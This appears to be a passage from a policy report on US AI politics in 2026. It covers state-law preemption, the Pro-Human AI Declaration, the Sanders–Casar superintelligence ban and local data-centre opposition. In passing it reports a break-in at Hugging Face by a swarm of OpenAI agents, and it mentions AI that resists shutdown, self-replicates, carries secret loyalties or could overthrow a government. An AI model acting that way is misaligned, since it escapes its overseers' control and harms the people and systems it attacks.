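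After Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, Trahan proposed what she calls floor preemption, under which federal rules would replace only weaker state laws and states could still pass stricter ones. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her new version would also require disclosures and audits when a company uses AI to build new models with little human involvement. That would bring the bill closer to the AI safety movement's main concern. Her new version would also give the industry much less of the uniformity it wants, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

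As of early December 2026, the alliance had kept Congress from overriding state AI laws for a year and a half, but it had not passed a federal law of its own. The closest candidate is the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a bipartisan law against sexual images made or shared without consent, including AI fakes. Trump signed it in May 2025, before the fight over the ban had fully begun, and the Congressional Record (2025) credits it to Cruz, the ban's main champion.

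Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats in January, so Trahan's bill would need at least four Republican votes to end debate. Hawley and others who opposed the 2025 ban might provide those votes, but this time they would have to vote for new federal duties on AI companies. Trump could still veto the bill, and his White House has already called a milder version in Utah unfixable.

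## The Pro-Human AI Declaration and its signatories' rival remedies

The alliance that stopped Congress from blocking state AI laws never had to write down what it wanted instead. The Future of Life Institute has tried to get left and right to put what they want in writing, first in a one-sentence statement on superintelligence and later in a longer declaration with a section on concentrated power.

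The sentence, published in October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, Bannon, and Glenn Beck, the conservative broadcaster who founded Blaze Media. The demand didn't mention concentrated power, and signatories didn't have to say why they wanted the ban. A Christian who thinks nothing should supersede human beings could sign alongside a computer scientist who expects humans to lose control of the machines, in what Sunstein would call an incompletely theorised agreement.

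### A private meeting in New Orleans

The institute then looked for people who would agree on more than one sentence. From 26 to 28 January 2026, about 90 people met at a Marriott hotel in New Orleans without knowing beforehand who else was coming. Nguyen (2026), in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, reported in The Verge that church leaders and conservative academics sat next to union representatives. The participants who spoke to her said that Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the institute, had invited them. He had tried out the idea at an earlier meeting in Manhattan.

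The institute invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, a director at the institute, told Nguyen that this was deliberate, because companies' size and money tend to make their views dominate such events. The institute had included the industry in 2017, when its principles for AI research, written at a conference in Asilomar, California, had the support of Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. Anthony Aguirre, another co-founder, said that these former colleagues now headed companies racing to beat one another, and that only the US government could have restrained them, but it had taken their side. His account suggests that some people in the AI safety movement adopted the power framing because of their experience with these executives, and not only because it attracts allies.

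The participants agreed quickly, which surprised Joe Allen, the conservative writer who later left Humans First. Even the least popular position in the declaration had 94% approval, but this is weak evidence of agreement between left and right. An early version of the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), posted with the meeting's agenda, lists the participants' employers, including the Heritage Foundation, Bannon's *War Room* programme, the ACLU and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, which belongs to the largest American union federation. Of the nearly 100 people listed, about a dozen worked for the Future of Life Institute and only about four for organisations plainly on the right. If 90 people voted, all four could have opposed a position and it would still have passed with more than 94%. Some of the religious participants may also have been conservatives, so the number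 on the right was probably higher.

### Six principles on concentrated power

The Future of Life Institute released the declaration on 4 March. It has 33 principles in five groups, including six in the second group, "Avoiding Concentration of Power". Most of these six include a phrase that a progressive would like and one that a conservative would like, but contain little detail about what anyone should do.

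| Principle | Words that appeal to the left | Words that appeal to the right | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI Monopolies | "monopolies", "concentrate power" | "innovation", "entrepreneurship" | Whether to break up large firms or make it easier to start new ones |
| Shared Prosperity | "shared broadly" | "economic prosperity" | Whether to share through taxes, wages, share ownership or growth |
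| No Corporate Welfare | No exemption from "regulatory oversight" | No "government bailouts" | Which oversight, and by whom |
| Genuine Value Creation | None in particular | None in particular | What counts as "authentic value" |
| Democratic Authority Over Major Transitions | No "corporate" decree, and a say over "work" | No "government decree" | Whether democratic support means a law, an election or a poll |
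| Avoid Societal Lock-In | None in particular | None in particular | Who decides that a change is irreversible |

The principle on monopolies says only that they "must be avoided". A follower of Brandeis can read this as a reason to split up the largest companies, and a follower of Hayek as a reason not to create licences that only those companies can afford. Each would see the other's policy as the cause of the problem. The Project Liberty Institute, a signatory, more or less admitted this difficulty. It endorsed the declaration's general vision but added, in a note that the Future of Life Institute published, that the provisions on liability and competition "will need elaboration" before they can become policy.

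The principle on corporate welfare is the most specific of the six. A senator who voted to rescue a failing AI company with public money would clearly violate it, whatever the reason. Bailouts have angered both sides before, and the 2008 bank bailout helped produce the Tea Party on the right and Occupy Wall Street on the left. The other half of the principle, that AI companies should not be exempt from oversight, is easier to accept when nobody has to specify whether a state, a federal agency or a court would oversee them.

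The fifth principle, on democratic authority, comes closest to covering all of AI-enabled power concentration, because it rejects "unilateral corporate or government decree" over AI's role in society. This is a problem for Bannon, who wants the president to act without waiting for Congress. He could answer that voters elected Trump, so an order from him already has democratic support. But then the principle would hardly restrain an elected president, and a progressive who signed it to restrain Trump would feel cheated.

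The principle against lock-in seems to come from the AI safety movement. It covers anything that would "irreversibly limit our agency over our future", including a permanent dictatorship or an AI system that takes control. Neither party has a traditional position on lock-in. The principle on value creation has little to do with power, and hardly anyone could object to it.

The six principles barely address how a government might misuse AI. Another part of the declaration says that AI must protect free speech, religious practice and privacy, and must be free of "authoritarian interests". But the declaration also calls for independent overseers with "genuine authority to understand, prohibit, and override" highly autonomous AI. It doesn't explain who would restrain the overseers, which is the first thing many libertarians would ask.

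### Agreement with the spirit

The January text commits its signatories only to agreeing "with the spirit" of the principles. This qualification allowed a teachers' union and the president of the National Association of Evangelicals to sign the same list, but it also makes a signature poor evidence of support for any particular principle. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute also used the word "spirit" in a supplementary statement on the Future of Life Institute's website, then listed eight demands of its own, including stronger collective bargaining rights, copyright protection and a role for workers in AI research. The statement also warns against treating AI adoption as inevitable. Many of the declaration's conservative signatories would probably have refused to sign the institute's demands.

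By 23 November 2026, 908 individuals and 313 organisations had signed the declaration. The number of organisations is a weak measure of support, because an earlier list counted several twice and included small marketing firms alongside national unions. One signatory from the AI industry is Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and later joined Microsoft to lead its consumer AI business. In November 2025 he had announced a Microsoft team to build what he calls "humanist superintelligence", which he says will remain under human control. He can agree with the spirit of a ban on dangerous superintelligence while working towards a kind he considers safe.

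One of the declaration's principles, headed "No Superintelligence Race", repeats the October demand almost word for word. Others require powerful AI to have an off-switch and forbid developers to design systems to copy themselves, improve themselves without human involvement or resist being shut down. Catastrophic AI risk is therefore much more prominent here than in the campaign for state laws, where hardly anyone mentioned it. This is only moderate evidence against Leicht's fear that broader allies will neglect extinction risk, because an AI safety organisation chose the guests and coordinated the text, so its main concern was likely to survive. The evidence would be stronger if a union or a church that had joined to protect jobs or children later refused to support a bill because it lacked the ban on superintelligence.

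Randi Weingarten, the president of the American Federation of Teachers, helped draft the declaration but couldn't attend the meeting. She told Nguyen that her union alone could put only limited pressure on lawmakers over child safety, but that unions, religious groups and political opponents acting together would make them nervous. These groups don't need to agree on much to have that effect, because a senator who hears from a union and an evangelical church in the same week may worry about both even if they want different laws.

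But the pressure has to turn into votes at some point, and the institute, as a charity, cannot legally endorse candidates. It has instead spent $8 million on an advertising campaign in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, according to an AFP report in Dawn. Alan Minsky, who heads the Progressive Democrats of America and attended the meeting, told Nguyen in March that he could not foresee political opposition to the declaration from either left or right. AFP also reported fierce criticism of the institute from Silicon Valley and the White House, where people accused it of "AI doomerism" that would help China.

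### Sanders and Bannon at the Assembly

On 15 September 2026, nearly 300 people attended the institute's Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. Members of Congress from both parties spoke, including the Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Chip Roy and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal. The weekend before the Assembly, Dario Amodei had published an essay promising to rein in Anthropic's most advanced work, and Altman and Musk had endorsed it. Shepard and Birnbaum (2026) reported in *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* that Amodei's two main reasons were AI's growing ability to improve itself and the July break-in at Hugging Face by a swarm of OpenAI's agents.

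The programme was as broad as the list of signatories. Two parents described how chatbots had misled their children, who later killed themselves. The actress Ashley Judd spoke about bias against women, and institute staff discussed automated weapons and superintelligence. Someone who came for one of these subjects might not have cared much about the others.

Bernie Sanders warned about both concentrated power and catastrophic AI risk in one speech. He said "a handful of the richest people in the world" had made virtually all the decisions about AI, with almost no say for the public. He also warned that AI more intelligent than people would escape their control, and compared superintelligence to nuclear weapons. He promised a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI development until there were clear safety rules. He also wanted binding international rules, and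 urged Trump to negotiate a treaty with Chinese president Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI. "Regulating AI is not a progressive issue," he said (Curi, 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*), but he also called Trump's ignorance about AI "truly embarrassing".

Bannon spoke next and praised Sanders for doing "a great job of summarizing the risk". He said they had very different opinions of the president but were trying to rise above partisanship. Like Sanders, he attacked the technology companies' owners as oligarchs. He also accused them of covering up the danger of their products and of using the crisis to create "a moat, a cartel", according to Scripps News. In his view, the companies want the public to bear the risks, including the cost of any bailouts, while they keep the profits. He told the audience "We're not doomers", but he also spoke of the "bottomless pit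 abyss of the downside".

His remedies were different. "This is not legislation; this has to be executive action," he said, arguing that legislation would be very complicated and take a long time. He also wanted to cut China off from American chips and other AI technology before turning to domestic rules. WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026), an NPR report, quotes him as saying the government should take "all Chinese nationals out of the labs and back to mainland China". NPR saw little sign that the two men agreed on how to regulate AI.

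Sanders and Bannon largely fear the same people, the billionaires who run AI companies, and both think these men have escaped democratic control. But each would rely on someone the other distrusts. Sanders wants an agreement with the Chinese government, which Bannon regards as the most dangerous power of all. Bannon would have the president decide alone, but Sanders thinks this president doesn't understand the subject.

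A treaty and an embargo can coexist. The United States restricted the Soviet Union's access to advanced technology for decades while negotiating limits on nuclear weapons with it, and a Chinese government short of chips might have more reason to accept a pause. But an AI treaty would need inspections and probably a good deal of contact between experts. Expelling researchers because of their nationality would make that contact harder. It would also give officials sweeping power over individuals, which civil libertarians who signed the declaration would have good reason to oppose.

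Part of the disagreement over Congress is about timing. Bannon has said he eventually wants a regulator something like the old Atomic Energy Commission, which Congress created in 1946. A president can't create an agency with such powers by executive order, so Bannon also needs legislation, though later than Sanders does.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders had announced his bill on 3 September with Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. The announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, presents the bill as a way "to stop AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control", which combines both fears. Sanders and Casar unveiled the bill on 23 September, eight days after the Assembly.

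The bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, have published two definitions of superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, includes any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Companies could dispute whether some existing models already meet that definition. The sponsors' press release, which appears in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, requires a system to exceed people across most domains. Both definitions also cover AI capable of disempowering humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government.

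That last clause is a rare attempt to address catastrophic AI risk and concentrated power in the same law. A system able to overthrow the government would be illegal whether it acted for itself or for the head of the company that built it, so the ban would cover Hadshar's scenario of an executive with secretly loyal models. It would do less to stop an official who already controls the government. The ban would apply to a president who used AI to stay in power permanently only if a court decided that the system could disempower humanity.

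Besides the ban, the bill would pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence is running and has written safety rules. The department would monitor the most capable systems throughout their development and use. It would also supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as avoiding shutdown or carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks, and the destruction of any superintelligence. Developers would need federal approval before releasing advanced systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). People who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call a corporate death penalty.

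Casar emphasised that the bill also targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better versions of themselves without people. The bill would therefore interrupt the feedback loop that both Hadshar and the AI safety movement worry about. Several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, said that on the current path the most likely result was "an existential catastrophe for humanity".

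The department raises the oversight problem Hadshar describes. The president would nominate its secretary, and a new president could choose a different one. Under the bill, a Trump appointee would judge whether Anthropic's or xAI's next model was safe to release. Sanders has to trust that the law's text and its scientific advisers would restrain that person. The ban is less vulnerable than the approval process because Congress would define superintelligence itself, but someone would still have to decide which systems met the definition.

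Both sponsors caucus with the Democrats, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes the bill as a proposal of leading progressives. When Sanders first announced the plan, Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that he had not released the full text and that it was unclear how many members would back it. By the time the text appeared, the House was due to be away until after the November elections, and Shepard and Birnbaum expected the short session that followed to focus on the Pentagon's budget.

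Casar and Sanders said the bill should be a top priority if Democrats won Congress, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Democrats have since won both chambers, but any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 lapses, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce theirs. Like Trahan's bill, it would need at least four Republican senators to end debate. Overriding a veto would take at least eleven. Bannon might be able to persuade some Republicans, but so far he has told his supporters to pressure Trump, not the Senate.

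### What Bannon asked of the president

In May 2026 more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Bannon, signed a letter from Humans First, which was by then a purely conservative group. According to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), they asked the president to examine and approve the most powerful new AI models before their release. Sanders proposed something very similar four months later. Both proposals would require federal permission to release the strongest models, and they differ mainly on whether the power to refuse it should come from the president or a statute.

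Bannon's support for compulsory approval seems to conflict with his warning about a cartel. He could reply that the rule would cover only the most powerful models, but a smaller firm that caught up would have to go through the same process as its much richer competitors.

The same month, Trump cancelled a planned signing ceremony for an order on AI rules. According to Democracy Now!, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, an investor who had advised the White House on AI, had reportedly warned him about the order. He did sign an order in June. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* explains that it created a voluntary process for developers to share their models with the government before release, whereas Bannon had asked for compulsory approval. Executive action is faster than legislation, but if the report of the warnings is right, it is also easier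 for a few rich men to influence, since they have to persuade only one person.

### The White House and Speaker Johnson respond

Trump dismissed the campaign before the Assembly began. On 13 September he told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins" and complained of "negative forces" raising the issue, according to WKNO's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026). The next day he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and said the only guardrail the technology needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". For anyone who fears concentrated power, this is about the worst answer, because it relies entirely on one man's judgement and doesn't account for his successors.

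At the United Nations on 22 September, Trump promised that his government would "only encourage superintelligence". He seems to have meant AI in general, since he said in the same speech that official documents would replace "artificial" with "super". He said the older word made the intelligence sound fake. Even so, his promise makes a veto of the Sanders–Casar bill very likely.

Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, was more open to some rules. He said Congress would "potentially" need to impose guardrails, but that companies should be responsible for policing safety and that a moratorium would let China overtake the United States. The concern about China is a serious objection to the bill, because its domestic pause would begin immediately, while a treaty with China might take years or never come. If Chinese developers continued, the pause could move power from American companies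 to the Chinese government, which does not answer to voters. The objection is much weaker against audits or whistleblower protections, which would slow development only a little.

Sanders and Bannon answer Johnson differently. Sanders would ask China to stop as well, while Bannon would use an embargo to keep it from continuing. Either plan could fail, because China may refuse to sign an agreement or may cheat on one, and Chinese firms may evade an embargo or respond to it by making better chips of their own. The two plans overlap more than their speeches suggest, though, because the Sanders–Casar bill would also direct the government to use export controls to prevent superintelligence abroad.

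Ten House members from both parties had asked their leaders to speed up existing AI oversight bills. The administration instead chose a voluntary accord with the companies. Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The Associated Press described it as a deal to "self-police" in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord did not give Sanders or Bannon what they had asked for two weeks earlier, when Sanders demanded binding rules instead of voluntary standards and Bannon warned against giving these executives "carte blanche".

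### How much the signatories agree on

The declaration claims the support of a "remarkably broad coalition", which is a fair description of its signatories. Nguyen wrote that she had never seen such a wide range of names on one political document. Some critics doubt that the breadth is genuine. The Bull Moose Project, a group aligned with Trump's America First politics, claimed that effective altruists hire Republican lobbyists "to provide them cover" while their staff, donors and policies remain overwhelmingly Democratic, according to the Washington Examiner. Sacks called Humans First "a censorship power play", according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*. But Bannon was attacking technology billionaires long before the declaration, and an institute that wanted only the appearance of conservative support was unlikely to choose someone who embarrasses so many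 of its other allies.

Curi makes the better criticism that the speakers at the Assembly agreed on the need for stronger safeguards but not necessarily on what those should be. That is true of the event as a whole, but it understates how close its two main speakers are. Both want the government to be able to stop a dangerous model before release, would restrict China's access to chips, and object to leaving safety to the companies. They disagree most about who should have the authority to stop a model. A shared fear of concentrated power can't settle this, because any body strong enough to stop OpenAI or Google would itself hold a great deal of power.

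Each man's preference also depends on who is president. If a Democrat won in 2028, Bannon would probably be much less willing to let the White House approve AI models by order, and some progressives might come to favor executive action. A law designed to last through changes of president could divide the authority, for example by requiring that outside auditors and a congressional committee see the same test results as the president's officials. If it also required pre-release tests for the most powerful models and tighter controls on chips, it would build on demands that Sanders and Bannon have already made separately. It would leave out Sanders's permanent ban on superintelligence, the part of his bill that matters most to the AI safety movement.

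## Local opposition to data centres

Republican and Democratic opponents of data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models, have stopped or delayed dozens of projects, whereas the people who signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration have not yet stopped any construction. The election website Ballotpedia, cited in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026), counted 47 local votes on data centres in 2026 up to 4 November. Voters chose tighter controls in 46 of them. None of the alliances described so far has agreed so often on a specific remedy. It is less clear that these voters fear concentrated power, because most opponents talk about electricity, water and noise.

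### How a data centre reaches a community

A developer usually starts by reserving land, often farmland, near a power line, and then asks the town or county to rezone it for industry. Local officials may already have signed a secrecy agreement with the company, so residents sometimes hear about the project only shortly before the vote. Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, and two colleagues, one Republican and one Democrat, have introduced a bill in Congress against such agreements (Saxena, 2026, *Rep. Landsman Plans One 'Mega' Data Center Bill for Next Congress*).

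The developer also needs a grid connection. A big data centre can use as much electricity as a city, so the utility may have to build lines, substations or even power stations. State regulators then decide how to divide the cost among the utility's customers. Suppose a utility with a million households spends $600 million on equipment for one data centre and recovers $60 million a year from its customers. If the data centre pays half, each household pays $30 a year for equipment it didn't need, and perhaps $60 if the data centre closes early. But if the data centre pays the full $60 million plus $20 million towards the existing grid, each household saves $20 a year.

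States and towns compete for data centres with tax relief. Ohio's earliest agreements give Amazon, Meta and Google a sales tax break on any centre they build in the state until at least 2055, 2056 and 2058, according to WVXU's *Data center action one question facing Ohio lawmakers during lame duck* (2026). Ohio's Republican governor froze the break for new projects in 2026.

Neighbours live with the noise, water use and perhaps higher bills, while most of the profit goes to shareholders elsewhere. Wages offset little of this, because a finished data centre needs few staff.

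### How much opponents have stopped

According to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026), local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, between January and March 2026. The total for all of 2025 was $156 billion (The Online Citizen, *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects*, 2026). The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 in those three months (Fortune, 2026). Press headlines in September gave a figure of $68 billion for disrupted projects, apparently for the second quarter, so the first quarter may have been unusual.

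These totals need some caution because Data Center Watch's public summary doesn't explain how it decides that opposition caused a delay. Data Center Watch belongs to 10a Labs, an AI intelligence firm that sells the project-level data. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that power limits and equipment shortages are also delaying projects. A delay may also set a company back only a few months. Data Center Watch's earlier report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, found that opponents had blocked $18 billion of projects and delayed $46 billion over two years. If the proportions were the same in early 2026, opponents blocked about $37 billion of projects and delayed the rest.

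Support for restricting data centres appears to cross party lines. Edmond, Oklahoma, extended its ban by a 5–0 vote, and Independence County, Arkansas, has a moratorium until 2031. Between them, Republican and Democratic politicians have proposed statewide moratoriums in 14 states. In Ohio, which Trump won by 11 points in 2024, all 21 local measures passed in November. Those 21 communities may not vote like the rest of the state, so a poll of voters by party would be better evidence, but Democrats alone seem unlikely to have won all those votes.

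### A veto in Maine and a pause in Texas

Data centres divide state legislators along party lines more than they divide towns. In April 2026, Maine's legislature passed a bill to stop permits for data centres above 20 megawatts until November 2027. Democratic legislators supported it almost unanimously, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026), and most Republicans opposed it.

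Governor Janet Mills, also a Democrat, vetoed it. In *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*, she explained that she supported a pause but wanted an exemption for a $550 million data centre at a closed paper mill in the town of Jay. The mill had provided about 22% of the town's tax base. Jay had spent two years trying to attract a data centre, while many other towns were trying to keep them out. The project would bring more than 800 construction jobs and at least 100 permanent ones.

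The House voted 72 to 65 in favour of overriding the veto, about 20 votes short of the two-thirds needed, according to The Maine Monitor. A few Republicans voted to override, including Tracy Quint, who complained that poor communities were at the mercy of huge corporations that promised prosperity and had no obligation to deliver it. Mills did sign a separate law that bars data centres from the state's business tax incentives but does not stop their construction.

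Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, ordered an audit and a statewide pause on grid connections for data centres. He did so without waiting for his legislature. The pause is a strong measure because a finished data centre cannot run without electricity. It may also encourage developers to generate their own, a practice that Mother Jones' *Congress passes massive and controversial energy permitting bill* (2026) describes as fast-growing and often highly polluting.

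The pause could help some developers. By late 2025, companies had asked to connect more than 200 gigawatts of new large users to the main Texas grid, where record demand was about 85 gigawatts. Many of these requests were speculative, and developers often file several for one project. If the audit removes projects that nobody will build, the rest could get connected sooner.

Local governments in Texas have much less power than the governor. Earlier in the year, Hood County rejected a moratorium after a state senator threatened legal action and said the county had no authority to impose one, according to KBIA's *Temporarily banning data centers draws interest from some state, local officials* (2026). The small city of Jefferson passed a resolution against data centres about a week after Abbott's order, but a resolution doesn't stop construction.

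Governor Mills vetoed Maine's bill because it would have treated every large project alike until a fixed date. A governor who pauses projects by order can usually make exceptions and decide when the pause ends. That flexibility would have helped Jay, but it also gives companies a reason to seek the governor's favour. People who oppose data centres because they think a few people have too much power should probably prefer Maine's method, even though the bill failed. New York has since begun a year-long moratorium on the largest new centres.

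### The Ratepayer Protection Act

Congress first responded to voters' anger with a bill that required very little. The Ratepayer Protection Act would have told state regulators to consider making data centres pay for the grid upgrades they need. Regulators would have had to start within a year and finish within two, but they could have decided to change nothing. CBS News' *House passes bill to shield Americans from data center energy costs* reports that the House passed it by 417 to 3 on 16 September. The three opponents were progressive Democrats. The majority was so large more because the bill demanded little than because the parties agreed on much.

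The next day, Senate Democrats objected to passing it without a vote. Martin Heinrich of New Mexico proposed a compulsory version instead, but the Ohio Republican Bernie Moreno blocked it (Roll Call, *Ratepayer bill aimed at data center buildout blocked in Senate*, 2026). On 30 September the House bill got 57 votes, four of them from Democrats, but it needed 60 to begin debate. The Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, called the bill "toothless" (Roll Call, *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again*, 2026). The Republican leader accused Democrats of wanting to deny his party a win before an election.

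Congress then included a stronger rule in a much larger bill, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. The rule directs the federal energy regulator to change transmission prices so that large data centres pay for the infrastructure they need, according to Down To Earth's *US House passes bill to fast-track energy projects, limit environmental scrutiny* (2026). It covers centres that need more than 20 megawatts. But the bill also shortens environmental reviews and limits lawsuits against new projects, including data centres. The Senate passed it by 62 to 33 in November, and the House by 249 to 176 on 1 December. House Democrats voted against it by 165 to 46. Trump had said he supported the bill "100 percent", and as of early December it was waiting for his signature.

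Voters angry about their bills thus got some protection, but the same law would make data centres easier to build. For someone worried about the power of AI companies, this is close to a defeat. Ed Markey, who voted no, called the legislation a "greased-up slip n' slide" for data centres.

The parties also disagree about who should enforce payment. Landsman wants federal regulators to approve the rates that many utilities charge the largest data centres. His Republican opponent in November, Eric Conroy, agreed that the centres should pay but wanted local communities to decide, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Greg Landsman Wants Federal Rules on Data Center Power Costs* (2026).

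### What opponents complain about

Data Center Watch's earlier report found that the opposition came largely from local concerns, such as utility bills, water, noise, property values and green space. In North Carolina, where more than 30 local governments have paused development, opponents most often mention electricity demand, water, noise and effects on neighbourhoods, according to Carolina Journal's *Local data center moratoriums may carry statewide consequences*. La Nación's *California cities pull the plug on data centers* also lists the fear of losing jobs to AI as a reason for opposition. The table compares the reasons that five local governments and three individual opponents gave.

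| Opponent | Electricity or its cost | Water | Land, noise or pollution | Companies' wealth or power | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edmond, Oklahoma | – | – | Yes | – | Greenwood |
| Memphis, Tennessee | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Greenwood |
| Marshalltown, Iowa | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Greenwood |
| Boise, Idaho | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Greenwood |
| Independence County, Arkansas | – | Yes | – | – | Data Center Watch |
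| Lorraine McAvoy, resident | Yes | – | – | – | Fortune |
| Rania Masri, environmental campaigner | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Carolina Journal |
| Nicole Ghio, environmental campaigner | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | La Nación |

Two of the eight attacked the wealth of technology companies. Masri spoke of "Big Tech's greed", and Ghio said data centres promised a great future only for tech billionaires. Neither said that AI might let a few people escape democratic control. The sample is tiny and unsystematic, but it is consistent with the broader reports.

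Official statements probably understate how many people worry about power concentration. A council that refuses a building permit has to give reasons connected with land use, or the developer may sue and win. It can cite noise from cooling fans, but would struggle to cite Sam Altman's influence in Washington. Residents who dislike AI for any reason soon learn to raise water use at hearings. The two people in the table who criticised the companies were both professional campaigners, who can speak more freely than a council but may not represent their neighbours' views.

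### Distraction or proxy

In *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders accept the local complaints as legitimate but fear that opponents' effort is misdirected. They argue that AI companies can withstand losing many proposals and can usually win when a project matters to them. Opponents seem to do best against speculative, early-stage projects, which might never have gone ahead anyway. In Saline Township, Michigan, which has 3,000 people, officials rejected a data centre backed by OpenAI and Oracle, but the developers sued and obtained a settlement that let them build.

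Schneier and Sanders also think data centres are a small part of what the companies want. American firms are spending about $750 billion on them this year, but the market for business software alone is about twice that size, and the companies hope to capture the value of whole industries, including law, medicine and teaching. The building boom might even end if people start running smaller models on their own devices. The companies would then still have their wealth and political influence, and their opponents would have spent years on zoning. Schneier and Sanders would rather tax AI computation, strengthen state regulation, limit money in politics and develop publicly controlled AI.

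Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) takes nearly the opposite view of the same protests, arguing that data centres have become a proxy for people's feelings about AI because they are its most visible part. It describes the fight as "fundamentally" about whether democratic institutions or the owners of AI infrastructure will hold power. As evidence that both parties see this, it quotes the Republican senator Josh Hawley, who warns of a "concentration of capital, information, and political power", and the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren, who says that big technology companies have too much power over the economy, society and democracy.

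The two quotations show that left and right share a fear of large technology companies, but neither mentions data centres. Warren's words come from her 2019 plan to break up those companies, published more than three years before ChatGPT was released. They don't explain why a retired farmer in Ohio voted for a local ban in 2026. The proxy theory may still be true of many voters, since a person who feels powerless over AI can do more about a building site than about a model. But the theory needs evidence from the voters themselves, and most of what opponents have said is about local harms.

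Another defence of the protests is that they give people leverage over AI companies, whatever the protesters' motives. The legal scholar Zephyr Teachout has argued that companies like Google won't negotiate over democratic control of AI unless people block their data centres. A company that needs land and power by a certain date has something to lose. So far, though, opponents have used this leverage mainly to win changes to tax breaks, electricity charges and construction rules. A town could hardly make a rezoning vote depend on an audit of a model for secret loyalties, even if residents asked for one. A state legislature could more easily offer faster permits to developers that accept outside audits, but legislators would have to want the audits as much as lower electricity bills.

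Schneier and Sanders are therefore probably right that the movement has done little to reduce the companies' power over society. Their suggestion that the companies may be counting on this is less convincing. They offer no direct evidence that executives want the fight to be about data centres, and a firm racing its rivals has good reason to avoid delays.

Schneier and Sanders's alternative wouldn't reassure the AI safety movement either. They call the concentration of power and wealth in AI companies "the greatest existential risk facing society today" and want less "hyperbolic discussion of AI superintelligence" in election campaigns. If data-centre protesters took their advice, they would start demanding limits on concentrated power, but still not protection against AI that escapes human control. This is a version of the displacement that Leicht fears, in which concern about concentrated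 power displaces concern about extinction.

### The case for building

Many of the benefits are local too. Steve Scalise, the Republican House majority leader, said that tax revenue from Meta's $50 billion data centre in Louisiana had paid for a $50,000 bonus for every teacher in Richland Parish (The Western Journal, *Three Dems Voted to Shutdown Law Curbing Rising Electricity Costs*, 2026). His claim that studies prove data centres add nothing to grid costs is too strong, because the effect depends on how regulators divide those costs, but he is right that a large customer that pays its full share can lower everyone else's charges. Landsman, who wants stricter rules, says that cuts in state and federal funding have left many towns "desperate for revenue".

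Supporters of data centres also say that a local ban only moves a project elsewhere. Two Republican legislators in North Carolina argued that if their state refused data centres, Virginia or a foreign country would get the jobs and taxes. The objection is strongest against a ban in a single county. It also gives reason to doubt that local bans will slow the development of dangerous AI, since a model trained in the next state is just as capable.

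Bans that covered most of the country would have more effect, but they could also help the largest companies. If one firm already runs ten data centres and a newcomer has none, a moratorium stops both from building but lets the first firm keep its ten. As computing power becomes scarce, the newcomer has to rent it at a higher price, possibly from the same firm. The biggest companies can also afford years of lawsuits, as the case in Saline Township suggests, while a small developer may give up after losing one vote.

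This effect has limits. The largest firms have the most ambitious building plans, so a moratorium would restrict them most in absolute terms. A threshold like Maine's 20 megawatts also spares small centres. But a newcomer needs far more than 20 megawatts to train frontier models. To slow AI without protecting the leading companies, lawmakers would have to limit how much computing power any one company may use, including in the centres it already has. None of the moratoriums described here does that.

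## AI company money in the 2026 US midterm elections

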